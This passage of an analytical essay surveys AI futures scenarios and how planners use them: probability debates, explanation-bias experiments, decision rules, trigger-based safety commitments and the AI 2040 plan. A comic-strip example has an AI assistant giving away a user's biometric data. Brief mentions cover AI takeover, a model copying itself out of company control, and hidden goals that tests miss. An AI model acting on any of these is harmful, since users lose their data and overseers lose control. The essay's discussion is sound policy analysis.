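*Foresight on AI*, published in February 2026 by Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight organisation, has four scenarios about daily life. In one, AI is everywhere and privacy is scarce. In another, people rely on AI companions to make decisions. In a third, institutions use unreliable AI and nobody takes responsibility for its mistakes. In the fourth, AI transforms work and spreads the gains unevenly. In one comic strip, a father asks an AI assistant to find a coupon for pizza and later learns that the assistant gave away his biometric data to get it.

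These scenarios differ mainly in theme, so much of what they describe could happen in the same decade. People could have AI companions at home and tedious jobs checking AI's work. In each scenario, people benefit from AI but also lose some control over their own lives. For example, a landlord's software might reject a tenant without explanation, though her society can still change the law. No AI system takes over, and none of the four scenarios clearly involves human disempowerment.

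### Should scenarios have probabilities?

None of these four organisations assigns probabilities to its scenarios. The UK office puts them outside the scope of its report. The Centre for Future Generations considered including them but wanted readers to take each possibility seriously and study the decisions that could lead to it. Hobbs and colleagues thought the evidence was too uncertain, and the experts they consulted had little confidence in their own predictions.

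Climate scientists had the same argument a generation earlier. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions in its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000). Like the UK office, the panel assumed no new policies on its subject and assigned no probabilities to its scenarios. In its next assessment, it used the scenarios to project warming of 1.4°C to 5.8°C from 1990 to 2100.

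In *What is "dangerous" climate change?* (2001), the climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected that policymakers need to know how likely the different parts of such a range are. He argued that if experts refused to estimate this, people who knew less would guess instead. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakićenović, who had worked on the scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001) that scientists can estimate the probability of a physical process from repeated observations, but future emissions depend on social and political choices that have no such record.

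The same year, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper treated the emissions scenarios as equally likely in *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming*, as Schneider had predicted some users would. They calculated a 90% chance that warming would be between 1.7°C and 4.9°C. With equal weights, the result depends partly on how many versions of each kind of future the modellers happened to write. Many researchers later described the highest path in a newer set of climate scenarios as "business as usual". In *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters (2020) urged them to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one.

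This history supports Schneider's prediction about how people use scenarios without probabilities. But the newspaper coverage of *AI 2027* showed that giving probabilities doesn't prevent misunderstandings either. Grübler and Nakićenović's point about human choices also applies strongly to the UK scenarios, because any probability for one of them would have to be conditional on the government doing nothing, which almost nobody expects.

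Planners who don't put numbers on their scenarios still reveal some of their expectations. Hobbs and colleagues report that the experts' forecasts for 2030 matched the two middle scenarios, in which progress slows or continues. The Government Office for Science expects a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI, which counts against the Open Frontier scenario, where many companies and countries compete at the top. New measurements of AI's abilities quickly ruled out the level at which progress stops in the OECD's stalling scenario, so the office overstates its case when it says that collecting more data cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty.

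A story as detailed as Take-Off is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, so forecasters could instead assign probabilities to the three UK capability trajectories. They would first need to define the boundaries between the trajectories and add "none of these" to cover every other possibility. They could then estimate the chances of large benefits, disempowerment and both within each trajectory.

Readers would then know which futures the experts considered likely, and would not have to treat a detailed story as a forecast. Planners would still have their main worry, that people who see a 60% chance for one trajectory may stop thinking about the others. The experiments on belief digitization suggest that this worry is reasonable.

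## Whether considering several scenarios improves judgement

Scenario planners hope that people who have thought through several futures will rely less on any one of them. Psychologists have tested a simple version of this idea by asking people to explain how one outcome could happen and then how another could. Fewer experiments have tested scenario planning itself, and some of them measure how uncertain people feel but not whether their forecasts improve.

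### Explaining an outcome makes it seem likelier

In 1977, Lee Ross and colleagues gave people the case histories of psychiatric patients and asked them to explain why a patient might later do something such as commit suicide. Participants knew that the event was hypothetical, but explaining it still made them think it was more likely. Later studies found this "explanation bias" in predictions about elections and sport, and in one study people were still more confident a week later in the outcome they had explained. Someone who explains how AI could take control might therefore come to think it more likely without having learned anything new.

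The usual remedy is to have people explain the opposite outcome as well. In *Multiple Explanation*, Hirt and Markman (1995) asked whether explaining any alternative outcome would also work.

In their first study, 307 students read about a successful and an unsuccessful fire fighter. Each fire fighter had given two risky and two cautious answers on a test, so the material showed no link between risk-taking and success. Some students then explained why risk-taking might help a fire fighter, and estimated the correlation at 0.65 on average. Others explained why it might do harm, and estimated −0.17. A control group that explained nothing averaged 0.32. Groups that explained two different relationships averaged between 0.26 and 0.33, almost the same as the control group, whether the second explanation was the opposite of the first or "no relationship".

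In the second study, 548 students read about two high school football teams, Norwood and Medway, and then explained one or two possible results of their next game. Students who explained a convincing Norwood win and those who explained a convincing Medway win ended up 0.98 apart on a combined score, measured roughly in standard deviations. When students explained both a close and a convincing win for the same team, the gap between the Norwood and Medway groups was only 0.11.

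### The alternative has to be plausible

In the third study, in May and June 1993, Hirt and Markman asked 115 baseball fans how likely the Montreal Expos were to win their seven-team division. Before answering, most explained how the Expos could win, and some then explained how another team could win. The effect sizes below are calculated from the reported means and tests, and compare each group with the people who explained only an Expos win.

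| What participants explained | Average chance given to the Expos | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 1.14 |
| An Expos win only | 69% | – |
| An Expos win, then a St. Louis Cardinals win | 45% | 1.17 |
| An Expos win, then a Chicago Cubs win | 51% | 0.86 |
| An Expos win, then a win by a team of their choice | 45% | 1.18 |
| An Expos win, then a Florida Marlins win | 64% | 0.21 |

Explaining a win by the Cardinals or the Cubs removed most or all of the bias, but explaining a win by the Marlins, a new team that almost everyone expected to finish last, made no significant difference. Among people who explained wins by two teams, those who thought the second team less likely to win tended to give the Expos a higher chance (a correlation of 0.43).

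If AI scenarios work in the same way, adding a far-fetched future to a set would barely reduce a reader's confidence in the main one. Readers also differ in which futures they find far-fetched. Someone who finds the gradual disempowerment argument absurd may be as sure of a sudden AI takeover after explaining both scenarios as they were before.

### Why a second explanation helps

People do not seem to simply average the outcomes they have explained, because students who explained "risk-taking does harm" and "no relationship" gave correlations no lower than those who explained "risk-taking helps" and "no relationship". Nor does a second explanation seem to confuse people so that they retreat to the middle of the scale. The students who explained two relationships were as confident as everyone else, and their answers were not at the midpoint.

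Hirt and Markman think that explaining a second outcome makes people realise the result is less predictable than it seemed, so they imagine further outcomes themselves. The best evidence is people's predictions for the Philadelphia Phillies, who were leading the division at the time. People who had explained only why the Expos might win predicted that the Phillies would finish in position 3.2 on average. The average was 2 among people who had also explained why the Cardinals or Cubs might win, although nobody had asked them to think about the Phillies.

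The football study rules out a simpler explanation based on memory. Students who explained two Medway wins still mostly remembered facts that favoured Medway (69% of the relevant facts they recalled, compared with 62% in the control group), but their predictions were no longer biased. They do not seem to have made those predictions by counting the facts that came to mind.

It is less clear whether people need such an exercise or just a reason to be careful. Hirt and Markman cite a 1984 study in which having people consider the opposite reduced their bias, but telling them to be unbiased did not. In a 1995 study, though, people also became less biased when they expected to have to justify their judgements to others and have them compared with experts' judgements.

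Scenario exercises might make every future people imagine seem more likely. Hirt and Markman's baseball study found no sign of this, since explaining a win by the Cardinals, Cubs or Marlins did not significantly improve that team's predicted position. But a ranking is a poor test, because one team can rise only if another falls. AI could both bring large benefits and disempower humans, so someone who explained each outcome in turn could raise both probabilities without contradicting themselves. The study's participants never judged outcomes that could occur together, so the results don't show whether this would happen.

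### Undoing a bias is not the same as being right

Hirt and Markman call a judgement "debiased" when it returns to the level of the control group, but the control group may have been wrong too. In the fire fighter study, the control group estimated a correlation of 0.32 from material that contained none. This is not necessarily a mistake, since people may have had other reasons to believe that risk-taking helps fire fighters.

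The baseball estimates are harder to defend. The control group gave the Expos a 46% chance of winning, yet on average expected the Phillies to finish slightly higher. If they thought the two teams were about equally likely to win, that left only 8% for the other five teams combined. Giving a second explanation returned people's estimates to this questionable baseline.

The Phillies won the division. People who had explained a plausible alternative ranked the Phillies above the Expos, so they were more accurate than people who had explained only an Expos win. This is mildly encouraging, but it is a single result, and the Phillies were already in front.

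The experiments removed a bias they had created only minutes earlier, when researchers asked participants to explain an outcome and the participants became attached to it. An economist who has argued for twenty years that machines always create new jobs may be much harder to sway. However, explaining one outcome had less effect on people who knew more about baseball or football, so experts may need the remedy less.

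### Scenario planning and confidence ranges

Participants in scenario planning usually work through several complete futures, rather than just considering a second explanation. Two early experiments, by Paul Schoemaker (1993) and by Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek (1996), tested how this affects people's sense of uncertainty. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*. Before and after a simulated scenario exercise, participants estimated the future value of something if business carried on as usual, and gave a range that they were 90% sure would contain the true value. The researchers used the width of the range to measure how uncertain people felt.

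Schoemaker found that scenarios could widen people's ranges. That is an improvement if the ranges were too narrow to begin with, as they often are. But width alone doesn't show whether a forecast got better, because anyone can be right by giving a range from zero to infinity. One standard way to score a 90% range takes both into account:

score = width + 20 × distance by which the true value falls outside the range

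A lower score is better. In an invented example, a forecaster expects unemployment in 2030 to be between 4% and 8%, then reads some AI scenarios and widens the range to between 3% and 12%. The first range scores 4 if the true value falls inside it, and the second scores 9. If unemployment turns out to be 6%, the scenarios have made the forecast worse. If it turns out to be 9%, the first range scores 24 and the second still scores 9, so the scenarios have made the forecast much better. A study that records only the widths of the ranges can't distinguish these cases.

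Later experiments looked at decisions. In 2013, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported that scenario planning reduced the framing bias, in which people choose differently when the same facts are worded differently, and improved the quality of decisions. Better decisions are a more useful result than a wider range, but an improvement in a short experiment may not carry over to a company or ministry whose decisions have consequences for years.

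Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) studied how practitioners judged long-range investments. The practitioners tended to change their opinion of an investment according to how well it did in the scenario they had used, and after using several scenarios they leaned towards more flexible options. The first finding is a warning for anyone who reads only one AI scenario, because even an unlikely scenario can change an expert's judgement. The shift towards flexibility is closer to what planners hope for, but flexible options are worth their cost only if conditions change enough.

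### Asking for surprises

Many planners ask for extreme but plausible outcomes, as the UK government did for its first set of AI scenarios. Derbyshire and colleagues suspected that the word "plausible" keeps people too close to what they already expect, and that asking for "surprising" outcomes would work better.

In September 2021, 264 graduates recruited online gave high and low values for the number of Covid-19 deaths in England the following February and for UK house prices the following August. For each subject, they first saw a diagram of causes, such as vaccine immunity and social contact, and the latest figure (2,989 deaths in a month, or £264,244 for a house). Each group was asked for either "surprising", "plausible" or "probable" values. Each person saw a simple diagram for one subject and a complex one for the other. The table shows the average gap between the high and low values.

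| Prompt | House prices, simple diagram | House prices, complex diagram | Covid deaths, simple diagram | Covid deaths, complex diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Surprising" | £174,000 | £213,000 | 39,900 | 10,100 |
| "Plausible" | £100,000 | £83,000 | 4,000 | 10,700 |
| "Probable" | £66,000 | £85,000 | 5,100 | 5,200 |

For house prices, "surprising" clearly widened the range, with effect sizes of 0.66 compared with "plausible" and 0.85 compared with "probable". The Covid result is much weaker (0.29 and 0.33) and comes from the simple diagram, where answers varied so widely that a few enormous numbers probably accounted for most of the average. With the complex diagram, "surprising" gave a slightly narrower range than "plausible".

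The "plausible" and "probable" groups gave similar ranges, which differed a little for house prices (an effect size of 0.27) and not significantly for Covid deaths. The house-price difference is significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for a change only in the predicted direction. A complex diagram did not produce wider ranges than a simple one, although Derbyshire and colleagues had expected it to. Adding more causes to a scenario may therefore not make people more open to extreme results.

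Derbyshire and colleagues conclude that people understand "plausible" and "probable" in much the same way, but their evidence is mixed. At the end of the experiment, participants rated how well 11 descriptions fitted the word in their instructions. The group whose word was "surprising" put plausible and probable things together, but the other two groups distinguished a convincing causal story from a high likelihood.

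The larger problem is that participants were asked for surprising values, so they may have given more extreme ones just because they were following instructions. Nobody asked how likely they thought those values were, so the experiment doesn't show that they took extreme outcomes more seriously afterwards. It also didn't compare the ranges with what happened. Derbyshire and colleagues acknowledge that most participants were not experts, that they worked alone for about 20 minutes, and that the experiment covered only one of the eight stages of a method that normally brings a group together for days.

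The experiment still supports a modest change to planning. A team that wants extreme AI futures on its list should explicitly ask for surprises. It would then have to judge how likely each one is as a separate step.

### RAND's "Infinite Potential" games

RAND has run hundreds of simulations in which officials, business leaders and others respond to an imagined crisis involving advanced AI. In one set, participants played members of a US National Security Council committee, discussed what the crisis meant and recommended a response to the president.

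*Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026), a report by four RAND researchers published in November 2026, covers 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026. The games used two scenarios, one about an economic crisis and one about business and civil society, in which artificial general intelligence (AGI) severely disrupts the economy. Players from government, business and civil society warned in nearly every game that AGI could displace entire categories of workers very quickly and overwhelm existing safety nets. The report's main message is that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has.

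The players' conclusions are useful as a list of problems that people with relevant experience noticed when they tried to respond. They are much weaker evidence about what AI will do, because the scenarios already assumed severe disruption. The groups in the 26 games may also have agreed because they started from only two scenarios, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), an earlier report in the series, describes a scenario called "Two Moonshots", in which China announces a $200 billion effort to achieve AGI within twelve months and a US company claims to have achieved it already. Participants still held different views of the future after playing through the same crisis, and their recommendations depended on the assumptions they brought to the game about what counts as AGI and how much time was left.

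RAND makes a stronger claim on its page about the "Day After" AGI games, saying that they help people "refine their crisis-response decisionmaking". That may well be true, since practising a decision can expose gaps in a plan, but what players say during a game can't establish that they reason better afterwards. Rich Girven, who co-wrote the November report, calls the exercises "a growing empirical base for understanding the human side of AGI policy", and they do provide evidence of how people reason under pressure.

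Working through a single scenario may instead make judgement worse. Like the baseball fans who explained only an Expos win, a group that spends hours playing through one AI crisis may come away thinking that crisis more likely than before. Playing a second game with a different but plausible course of events might correct this.

Researchers could test whether considering several scenarios improves judgement by asking players, before and after a scenario game, for the probability of mass job loss, of large benefits and of both together. They could randomly assign some groups to play one scenario, others to play two, and others to spend the same time reading a briefing. They would also need to include questions that resolve within a year or so, to see whose forecasts were more accurate. Later, they would need to check whether the players' organisations had changed any plans.

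## Choosing actions for several futures

A government that has thought through several AI futures still has to choose one policy. It could plan for the future it considers most likely, choose the policy with the best average result, avoid the choice it might regret most, or look for a policy that does acceptably well in many futures. People who agree on every probability can still reach different decisions if they use different rules.

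### Four rules applied to one example

Suppose the four futures of the running example, with the same probabilities, describe where AI is heading on its present course. The government can accelerate AI development, restrict it heavily, or proceed with safeguards such as strict tests before each release. The scores below are invented. Zero means about as good as today, and each score includes the policy's effect, good or bad, on the future in that column.

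| Policy | Benefits only (40%) | Both (20%) | Disempowerment only (10%) | Neither (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 10 | −8 | −10 | 2 |
| Restrict | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Proceed with safeguards | 8 | 0 | −3 | 1 |

Someone who plans for the most likely future looks only at the first column and chooses acceleration. Acceleration also scores best in the last column, so it is the best policy in futures with a combined chance of 70%. Its supporters would probably be right, but if they were wrong, the losses would be very large.

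The second rule takes those losses into account. It multiplies each score by the chance of that future and adds the results, which gives the policy's expected value:

Accelerate: 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × (−8) + 0.1 × (−10) + 0.3 × 2 = 2.0
Restrict: 0.4 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.7
Safeguards: 0.4 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × (−3) + 0.3 × 1 = 3.2

The third rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, needs no probabilities. A policy's regret in a given future is how much worse it does than the best policy for that future. The rule picks the policy whose largest regret across all the futures is smallest.

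| Policy | Benefits only | Both | Disempowerment only | Neither | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 0 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Restrict | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Proceed with safeguards | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Safeguards rank first again, although they are not the best policy in any of the four futures. They are robust because they never do much worse than the best policy. But whether a policy is robust depends on what people will accept. If they insist that no future be worse than today, only restriction is robust.

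### What can change the answer

If the government became much more hopeful and gave the four futures chances of 85%, 5%, 2% and 8%, the expected values would become 8.1 for acceleration, 2.7 for restriction and 6.8 for safeguards, so acceleration would have the highest. The regrets would stay the same, because the regret rule doesn't use probabilities. Ignoring the probabilities is useful when nobody trusts them, but it is a weakness when there is good evidence for them, because a government that had almost ruled out disempowerment would still give up two points in the most likely future to guard against it.

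It also helps to know the probability at which the best choice changes. If the two futures with disempowerment keep their two-to-one ratio, and the other two keep theirs, acceleration has a higher expected value than safeguards once the total chance of disempowerment drops below about 17%. Two ministers who put that chance at 20% and 30% should both choose safeguards, so they don't need to resolve their disagreement before deciding. If their estimates were 10% and 20%, they would need to resolve it, because the lower estimate favors acceleration and the higher one favors safeguards.

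The scores also depend on values. Someone who cares more about prosperity than self-rule might score the "both" column at 5 for acceleration and 4 for safeguards. The expected values would then be 4.6 for acceleration and 4.0 for safeguards, so acceleration would rank first even though the probabilities hadn't changed.

In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff pointed out a stranger weakness of the regret rule. Adding an option that nobody would choose can change the choice between the others. Suppose someone proposes putting all AI under a single world agency, with scores of −2, 8, −12 and −3. Its largest regret is 12, so the government would reject it. But its 8 is now the best score in the "both" column, which raises the largest regret for safeguards to 8. The largest regret for restriction stays at 7, so the government would switch from safeguards to restriction.

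### Robust decision making

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) sets out a method for choosing policies under deep uncertainty, when people cannot agree on the probabilities or even the list of possible futures. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes two ways the usual approach of predicting first and then acting can fail in that situation. Either people cannot agree on a prediction and do nothing, or they trust one too much and their plan fails when events turn out differently.

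Robust decision making starts with the policy instead. Analysts build a computer model of whatever the policy affects and run it hundreds or thousands of times, each time with different assumptions. They then search the results for the conditions under which the policy fails, revise the policy and test it again. They can wait until the end to ask whether those conditions are likely enough to worry about. The 17% figure above came from a very small version of this search.

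Lempert and his colleagues tried the method on a century of economic growth and pollution. They found that fixed policies failed in many futures, and that strict emissions targets did better if governments could relax them when costs rose too high. The US Bureau of Reclamation later used the method to study water supply from the Colorado River.

This method is harder to use for AI. A river authority has decades of flow records and understands well how its reservoirs fill and empty. Nobody has a comparable model of how AI would affect elections or workers' bargaining power, so a thousand simulation runs might all contain the same mistaken assumption.

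Departments can do a simpler version by hand, without a model. The UK government suggests that officials test a plan against each of its five AI scenarios, find where the plan fails, and note which changes would help in several scenarios, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). Officials should also ask whether their own proposal would make some scenarios more likely. Five scenarios cover far fewer possibilities than a thousand model runs, but the exercise takes few resources.

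### Adaptive pathways

A government can spread its decisions over time. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues (2013) plan a sequence of actions by asking how long each one will keep working. For example, a dyke that is high enough today will be too low once the sea has risen by a certain amount. Engineers can often say what that amount is, even though they may not know when the sea will reach it.

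Planners find this point for every measure, list the measures that could replace it, and draw the possible sequences on a map like that of an underground railway, with stations where they can switch from one measure to another. The map shows how many later options each early choice leaves open. Haasnoot and her colleagues demonstrated the method on water management in the Rhine delta in the Netherlands.

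The plan also needs signposts, which are measurements to watch, and triggers, which are the values at which the next step begins. A trigger has to come well before the current defence fails, because a replacement such as a new dyke takes years to build. A government using this method for AI might begin with safeguards and track how often officials overrule the AI systems that advise them. If officials almost stopped overruling them, the government could restrict the systems' use.

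In the running example, much depends on the warning. Suppose a signpost gives a timely warning in every future where disempowerment is coming and never gives a false alarm. When warned, the government switches to restriction and receives the full score for it. The expected value of starting with safeguards rises from 3.2 to 3.7, but starting with acceleration has an expected value of 4.8. With a perfect alarm, the government should therefore accelerate until the alarm sounds.

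Now let m be the share of disempowerment futures in which the warning comes too late or not at all:

Accelerate first: 4.8 − 2.8m
Safeguards first: 3.7 − 0.5m

Starting with safeguards is better if m is above about 48%. If the alarm also goes off wrongly in a fifth of the futures without disempowerment, the threshold falls to about 38%. Much of the disagreement between people who want precautions now and people who want to move fast and react to problems could therefore be about whether warnings will arrive in time. The calculation also favors acceleration by assuming that a government that has raced ahead can restrict AI as effectively as one that did so from the start, which might not be true.

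### Commitments tied to what AI can do

AI companies have adopted something like signposts and triggers. Mengesha reports that, as of early 2026, Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" thresholds and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels all required stronger protections once tests showed that a model had reached a certain level of ability. The companies committed to hold back a model if the protections were not ready. A company with such a policy needs to notice when AI becomes able to help someone build a biological weapon, but it does not need to predict when that will happen.

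These policies still depend on a list of dangers. Most treat each hazard separately, and Mengesha describes cases they don't cover, such as a cyberattack that disables safety systems in biology laboratories, or a model that copies itself out of a company's control but can't improve itself. Anthropic has proposed that a company could lower its safeguards if a competitor passes the same threshold without them. That is an honest response to competition, but it means one careless company could lead all the others to weaken their protections.

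Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would state in advance how they would respond to particular scenarios. Companies might have to post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger conditions were met. The argument draws partly on climate cooperation experiments, in which participants who did not know where a catastrophic threshold lay stopped contributing enough to avoid it, even though they wanted to cooperate. A registry would show each organisation what the others planned to do, although the threshold for AI would remain unknown.

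*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes similar triggers for courts, ministries and other public bodies. Its framework is meant to work whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates. Institutions would classify each use of AI partly by whether its mistakes can be undone. Stricter controls or a suspension would start automatically if AI showed certain abilities or certain incidents occurred, and institutions would review the arrangement every three or six months. Xavier has not tested the framework, which rests mainly on the reasoning that acting too early may lock in a bad rule, while waiting for full evidence may allow serious harm.

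A trigger can also help people who disagree about the future agree on a policy in advance. Mills (2025), in *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future*, suggests an index of job disruption that would activate a tax on corporate equity. Legislators who doubt that AI will cause mass unemployment could vote for the tax because they would not expect it to take effect. A trigger works well here because lost income shows up in statistics and governments can replace some of it afterwards. But by the time the tax is activated, companies might be powerful enough to have the law repealed, as one would expect from the gradual disempowerment argument.

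All these schemes require someone to set the trigger in the right place. Mengesha points out that false alarms damage trust and create pressure to relax the rules, while missed alarms let harm build up. Companies also have a reason to keep their triggers vague, because precise ones limit what they can do later.

### When one remedy makes another danger worse

In the payoff example, a single policy did fairly well everywhere. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, describes a harder problem in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026). Barak imagines looking back on a disastrous decade and asks what could have caused it. The answers fall into five groups, which can overlap:

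- people use AI for a catastrophic attack, for example with a biological weapon
- AI systems disempower humans or harm them on a massive scale
- a few people use AI to take control of a democracy
- AI shifts the balance of power towards authoritarian countries
- many smaller problems combine into what Barak calls a "hot mess"

A government worried about biological weapons might limit powerful models to trusted users and stop companies from publishing their research. A government worried about a small group seizing power might instead make sure that journalists, courts and ordinary citizens all have access to strong AI. Both dangers are possible, and a policy against one could help cause the other, so it isn't enough to find out whether one of them is real and choose the matching remedy.

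Suppose, with invented figures, that the policies lead to these risks:

| Policy on access | Catastrophic misuse | A few people take power | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 2% | 12% | 14% |
| Open | 10% | 4% | 14% |
| Open, with monitoring and a few narrow limits | 5% | 5% | 10% |

Someone who thinks only about misuse will restrict access, while someone who thinks only about concentrated power will open it. If the two disasters are equally bad and their harms add up, the third policy has the lowest expected harm, however often the disasters coincide. The government therefore doesn't need to know their joint probability, though it would if the disasters made each other worse.

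Barak guesses that if AI turns out badly, the cause will probably be a combination of problems, and one of the essay's stories shows how this could happen. Job losses turn the public against AI. Terrorists then use AI in an attack that does serious but limited damage, and the US government panics and bans the general release of new models. The ban leads to secrecy and a much more dangerous race. The most powerful systems now exist only inside AI companies and security agencies. China starts a secret programme of its own, each side fears the other, and eventually one of them is tempted to strike first.

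Barak chooses between control and distribution separately for each danger. In cybersecurity, AI can find and fix flaws cheaply, and even a small hospital could have an AI system watching its network all night. Barak therefore expects defenders to benefit more than attackers, at least in the long run, and would spread the technology widely. The balance is less clear in biology. A model that refuses to answer dangerous questions can delay misuse, but freely available models will eventually catch up, so governments should use the delay to improve vaccines, virus detection and checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

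Monitoring could further reduce the conflict between control and distribution. A spy who expects only a refusal has little to lose by asking an American model for help, but may not try if the attempt could expose the whole operation. That would let companies keep their models widely available. But monitoring at this scale is also a form of control, and a government could use it against its opponents. Barak suggests that AI systems should do the monitoring under strict rules, with no human access to the data, but this would help only if someone outside the government can check the rules.

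Barak also argues that if more computing power brings more intelligence, defenders should win as long as the "good actors" have most of the computers. This argument has a similar gap, because somebody has to decide who the good actors are, and Barak's own concern about concentrated power is a reason not to leave that decision to a few people.

Barak lists steps that should help in most of these futures. Better technical safety reduces the risk of a takeover and makes AI more trustworthy for people who oversee the government. Up-to-date surveillance laws and a fair distribution of the economic gains would also help. Barak expects that people would notice warning signs if AI systems were on the path to a takeover, but also writes that tests for hidden goals will become harder as models improve. In the adaptive pathways example, this is a disagreement about the size of m.

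### Resilience

Some researchers try to rely less on any forecast. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world as electricity and the internet did, over decades and under human control. They know that many people disagree, and they do not ask policymakers to assume they are right. They also reject using expected-value calculations to choose policies, because they think nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. They prefer policies that people with very different values could accept, and that would still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them were wrong.

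Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, meaning society's ability to prevent damage from spreading and to recover from it. Hospitals with backup systems are safer whether an attack comes from a criminal, a foreign state or an AI system acting on its own. They oppose keeping powerful AI in a few hands, because a failure there would affect everyone and the arrangement would concentrate power.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) develop the idea in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announces the launch of a new research organisation. They now call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think people and organisations will change more slowly. They want a wide range of defences, of which giving AI systems the right goals is only one, and they call resilience the most neglected.

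Kapoor and colleagues also criticise people who point to slow institutions without asking whether those institutions could change. For example, AI may discover new drugs quickly, but clinical trials take years, so some people conclude that AI's effect on medicine will be small. Kapoor and colleagues would instead ask whether regulators could make testing faster without making it less safe. Faster testing would bring benefits sooner in almost any future where AI finds useful drugs.

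Resilience depends less on a forecast than most proposals do, but it still depends on one. Kapoor and colleagues expect capable models to remain widely available, which is a reason to prepare for misuse instead of trying to prevent access. If a few companies kept the best models to themselves, society would need different defences. Resilience also works best when institutions have time to notice a problem and respond. Backup systems would do little against the sudden takeover that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. Kapoor and colleagues seem to take this possibility seriously, since they plan regular tests of whether AI can carry out open-ended AI research, and the results could show their own view to be wrong.

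### "AI 2040: Plan A"

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, takes nearly the opposite approach and recommends one detailed course of action, called Plan A. The organization expects AI companies to build systems smarter than humans within one to ten years, and thinks the present race will probably end in extinction or in a tiny group holding all the power. In the launch post, also called *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) describe the plan as what should happen rather than as a prediction.

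In the story, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029. They pause new training while each country's inspectors check the other's data centres, then let progress resume slowly. Nearly all AI research becomes public, so dozens of companies in many countries can catch up with the leaders. AI reaches the level of the best human experts by 2035, and development pauses again while researchers work out how to make more powerful systems trustworthy. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

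This plan tries to avoid the conflict that Barak describes. It uses strict control over computer chips to slow development, and it uses open research and wide access to stop anyone from gaining too much power. Barak says the plan's amount of distribution was a pleasant surprise.

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reproduces the team's comparison of Plan A with its alternatives. Eli Lifland estimated how well each plan would turn out if the US government attempted it from early 2029. The last column gives the range of five team members' estimates of how likely each plan is to happen.

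| Plan | Avoids a takeover by misaligned AI | Leads to a great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China's AI projects and use the extra time for safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: regulate at home and limit exports | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company gives up some of its lead for safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
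| D: race at nearly full speed | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland has little confidence in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is much better than the other plans in the table. The team also considers outcomes between the best and worst futures. Even under Plan A, by these estimates, at least 30% of futures avoid a takeover without being great. Some of these might benefit most people greatly but leave power with a small group.

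Plan S, another alternative, would halt the development of more powerful AI indefinitely. Larsen (2026) lists it in *Plan A* among the plans that might compete with the team's recommendation, but Hamamoto's table has no figures for it. The comparison therefore supports choosing Plan A over racing much better than it supports choosing it over stopping.

The team recommends a plan that it thinks has at most a 15% chance of happening. That can make sense, since a plan can be worth promoting because few people are considering it. But somebody deciding where to work also has to consider how much difference they could make. By Lifland's figures, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A would raise the overall chance of avoiding a takeover by about 0.5 points. If Plan D has a 40% chance of happening, and the same effort could instead raise the chance of avoiding a takeover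 under it from 25% to 27%, the overall chance would rise by 0.8 points. The two-point improvement is invented, so this doesn't show that working on Plan D is better, but it does show that the best plan isn't necessarily the best one to work on.

Plan A also depends heavily on its forecast of AI progress. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of it, admits in *Introducing Plan A* that if AI brings only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, then "I'm wrong about everything and none of this really matters". That understates the harm of being wrong, because a government that had carried out the plan would have paused AI training and inspected data centres around the world for little reason. Alexander argues more convincingly that governments should have a plan ready in case a crisis comes. A government that prepared Plan A but adopted it only after agreed warning signs would risk much less if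 progress turned out to be slow, though it would also risk acting too late.

Larsen gives a good reason for writing one plan in such detail. Proposals designed to suit many futures are harder to judge, Larsen argues, because nobody has worked through what they would require in even one. A vague call for "international cooperation" seems robust mainly because it leaves out the difficult parts. Plan A is detailed enough for critics to find specific weaknesses. Tom Davidson, for example, objected that the plan lets the world build huge amounts of computing power while forbidding its use for faster AI research, so companies could redirect all of it at once if the agreement collapsed. Larsen responds by suggesting a version that limits the computers themselves.

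Larsen wants others to write equally detailed scenarios for competing plans and for changes to Plan A's assumptions. People could then see which plans still work when the assumptions fail. This resembles robust decision making, except that people would examine one story closely instead of running a model thousands of times.

### What hedging costs

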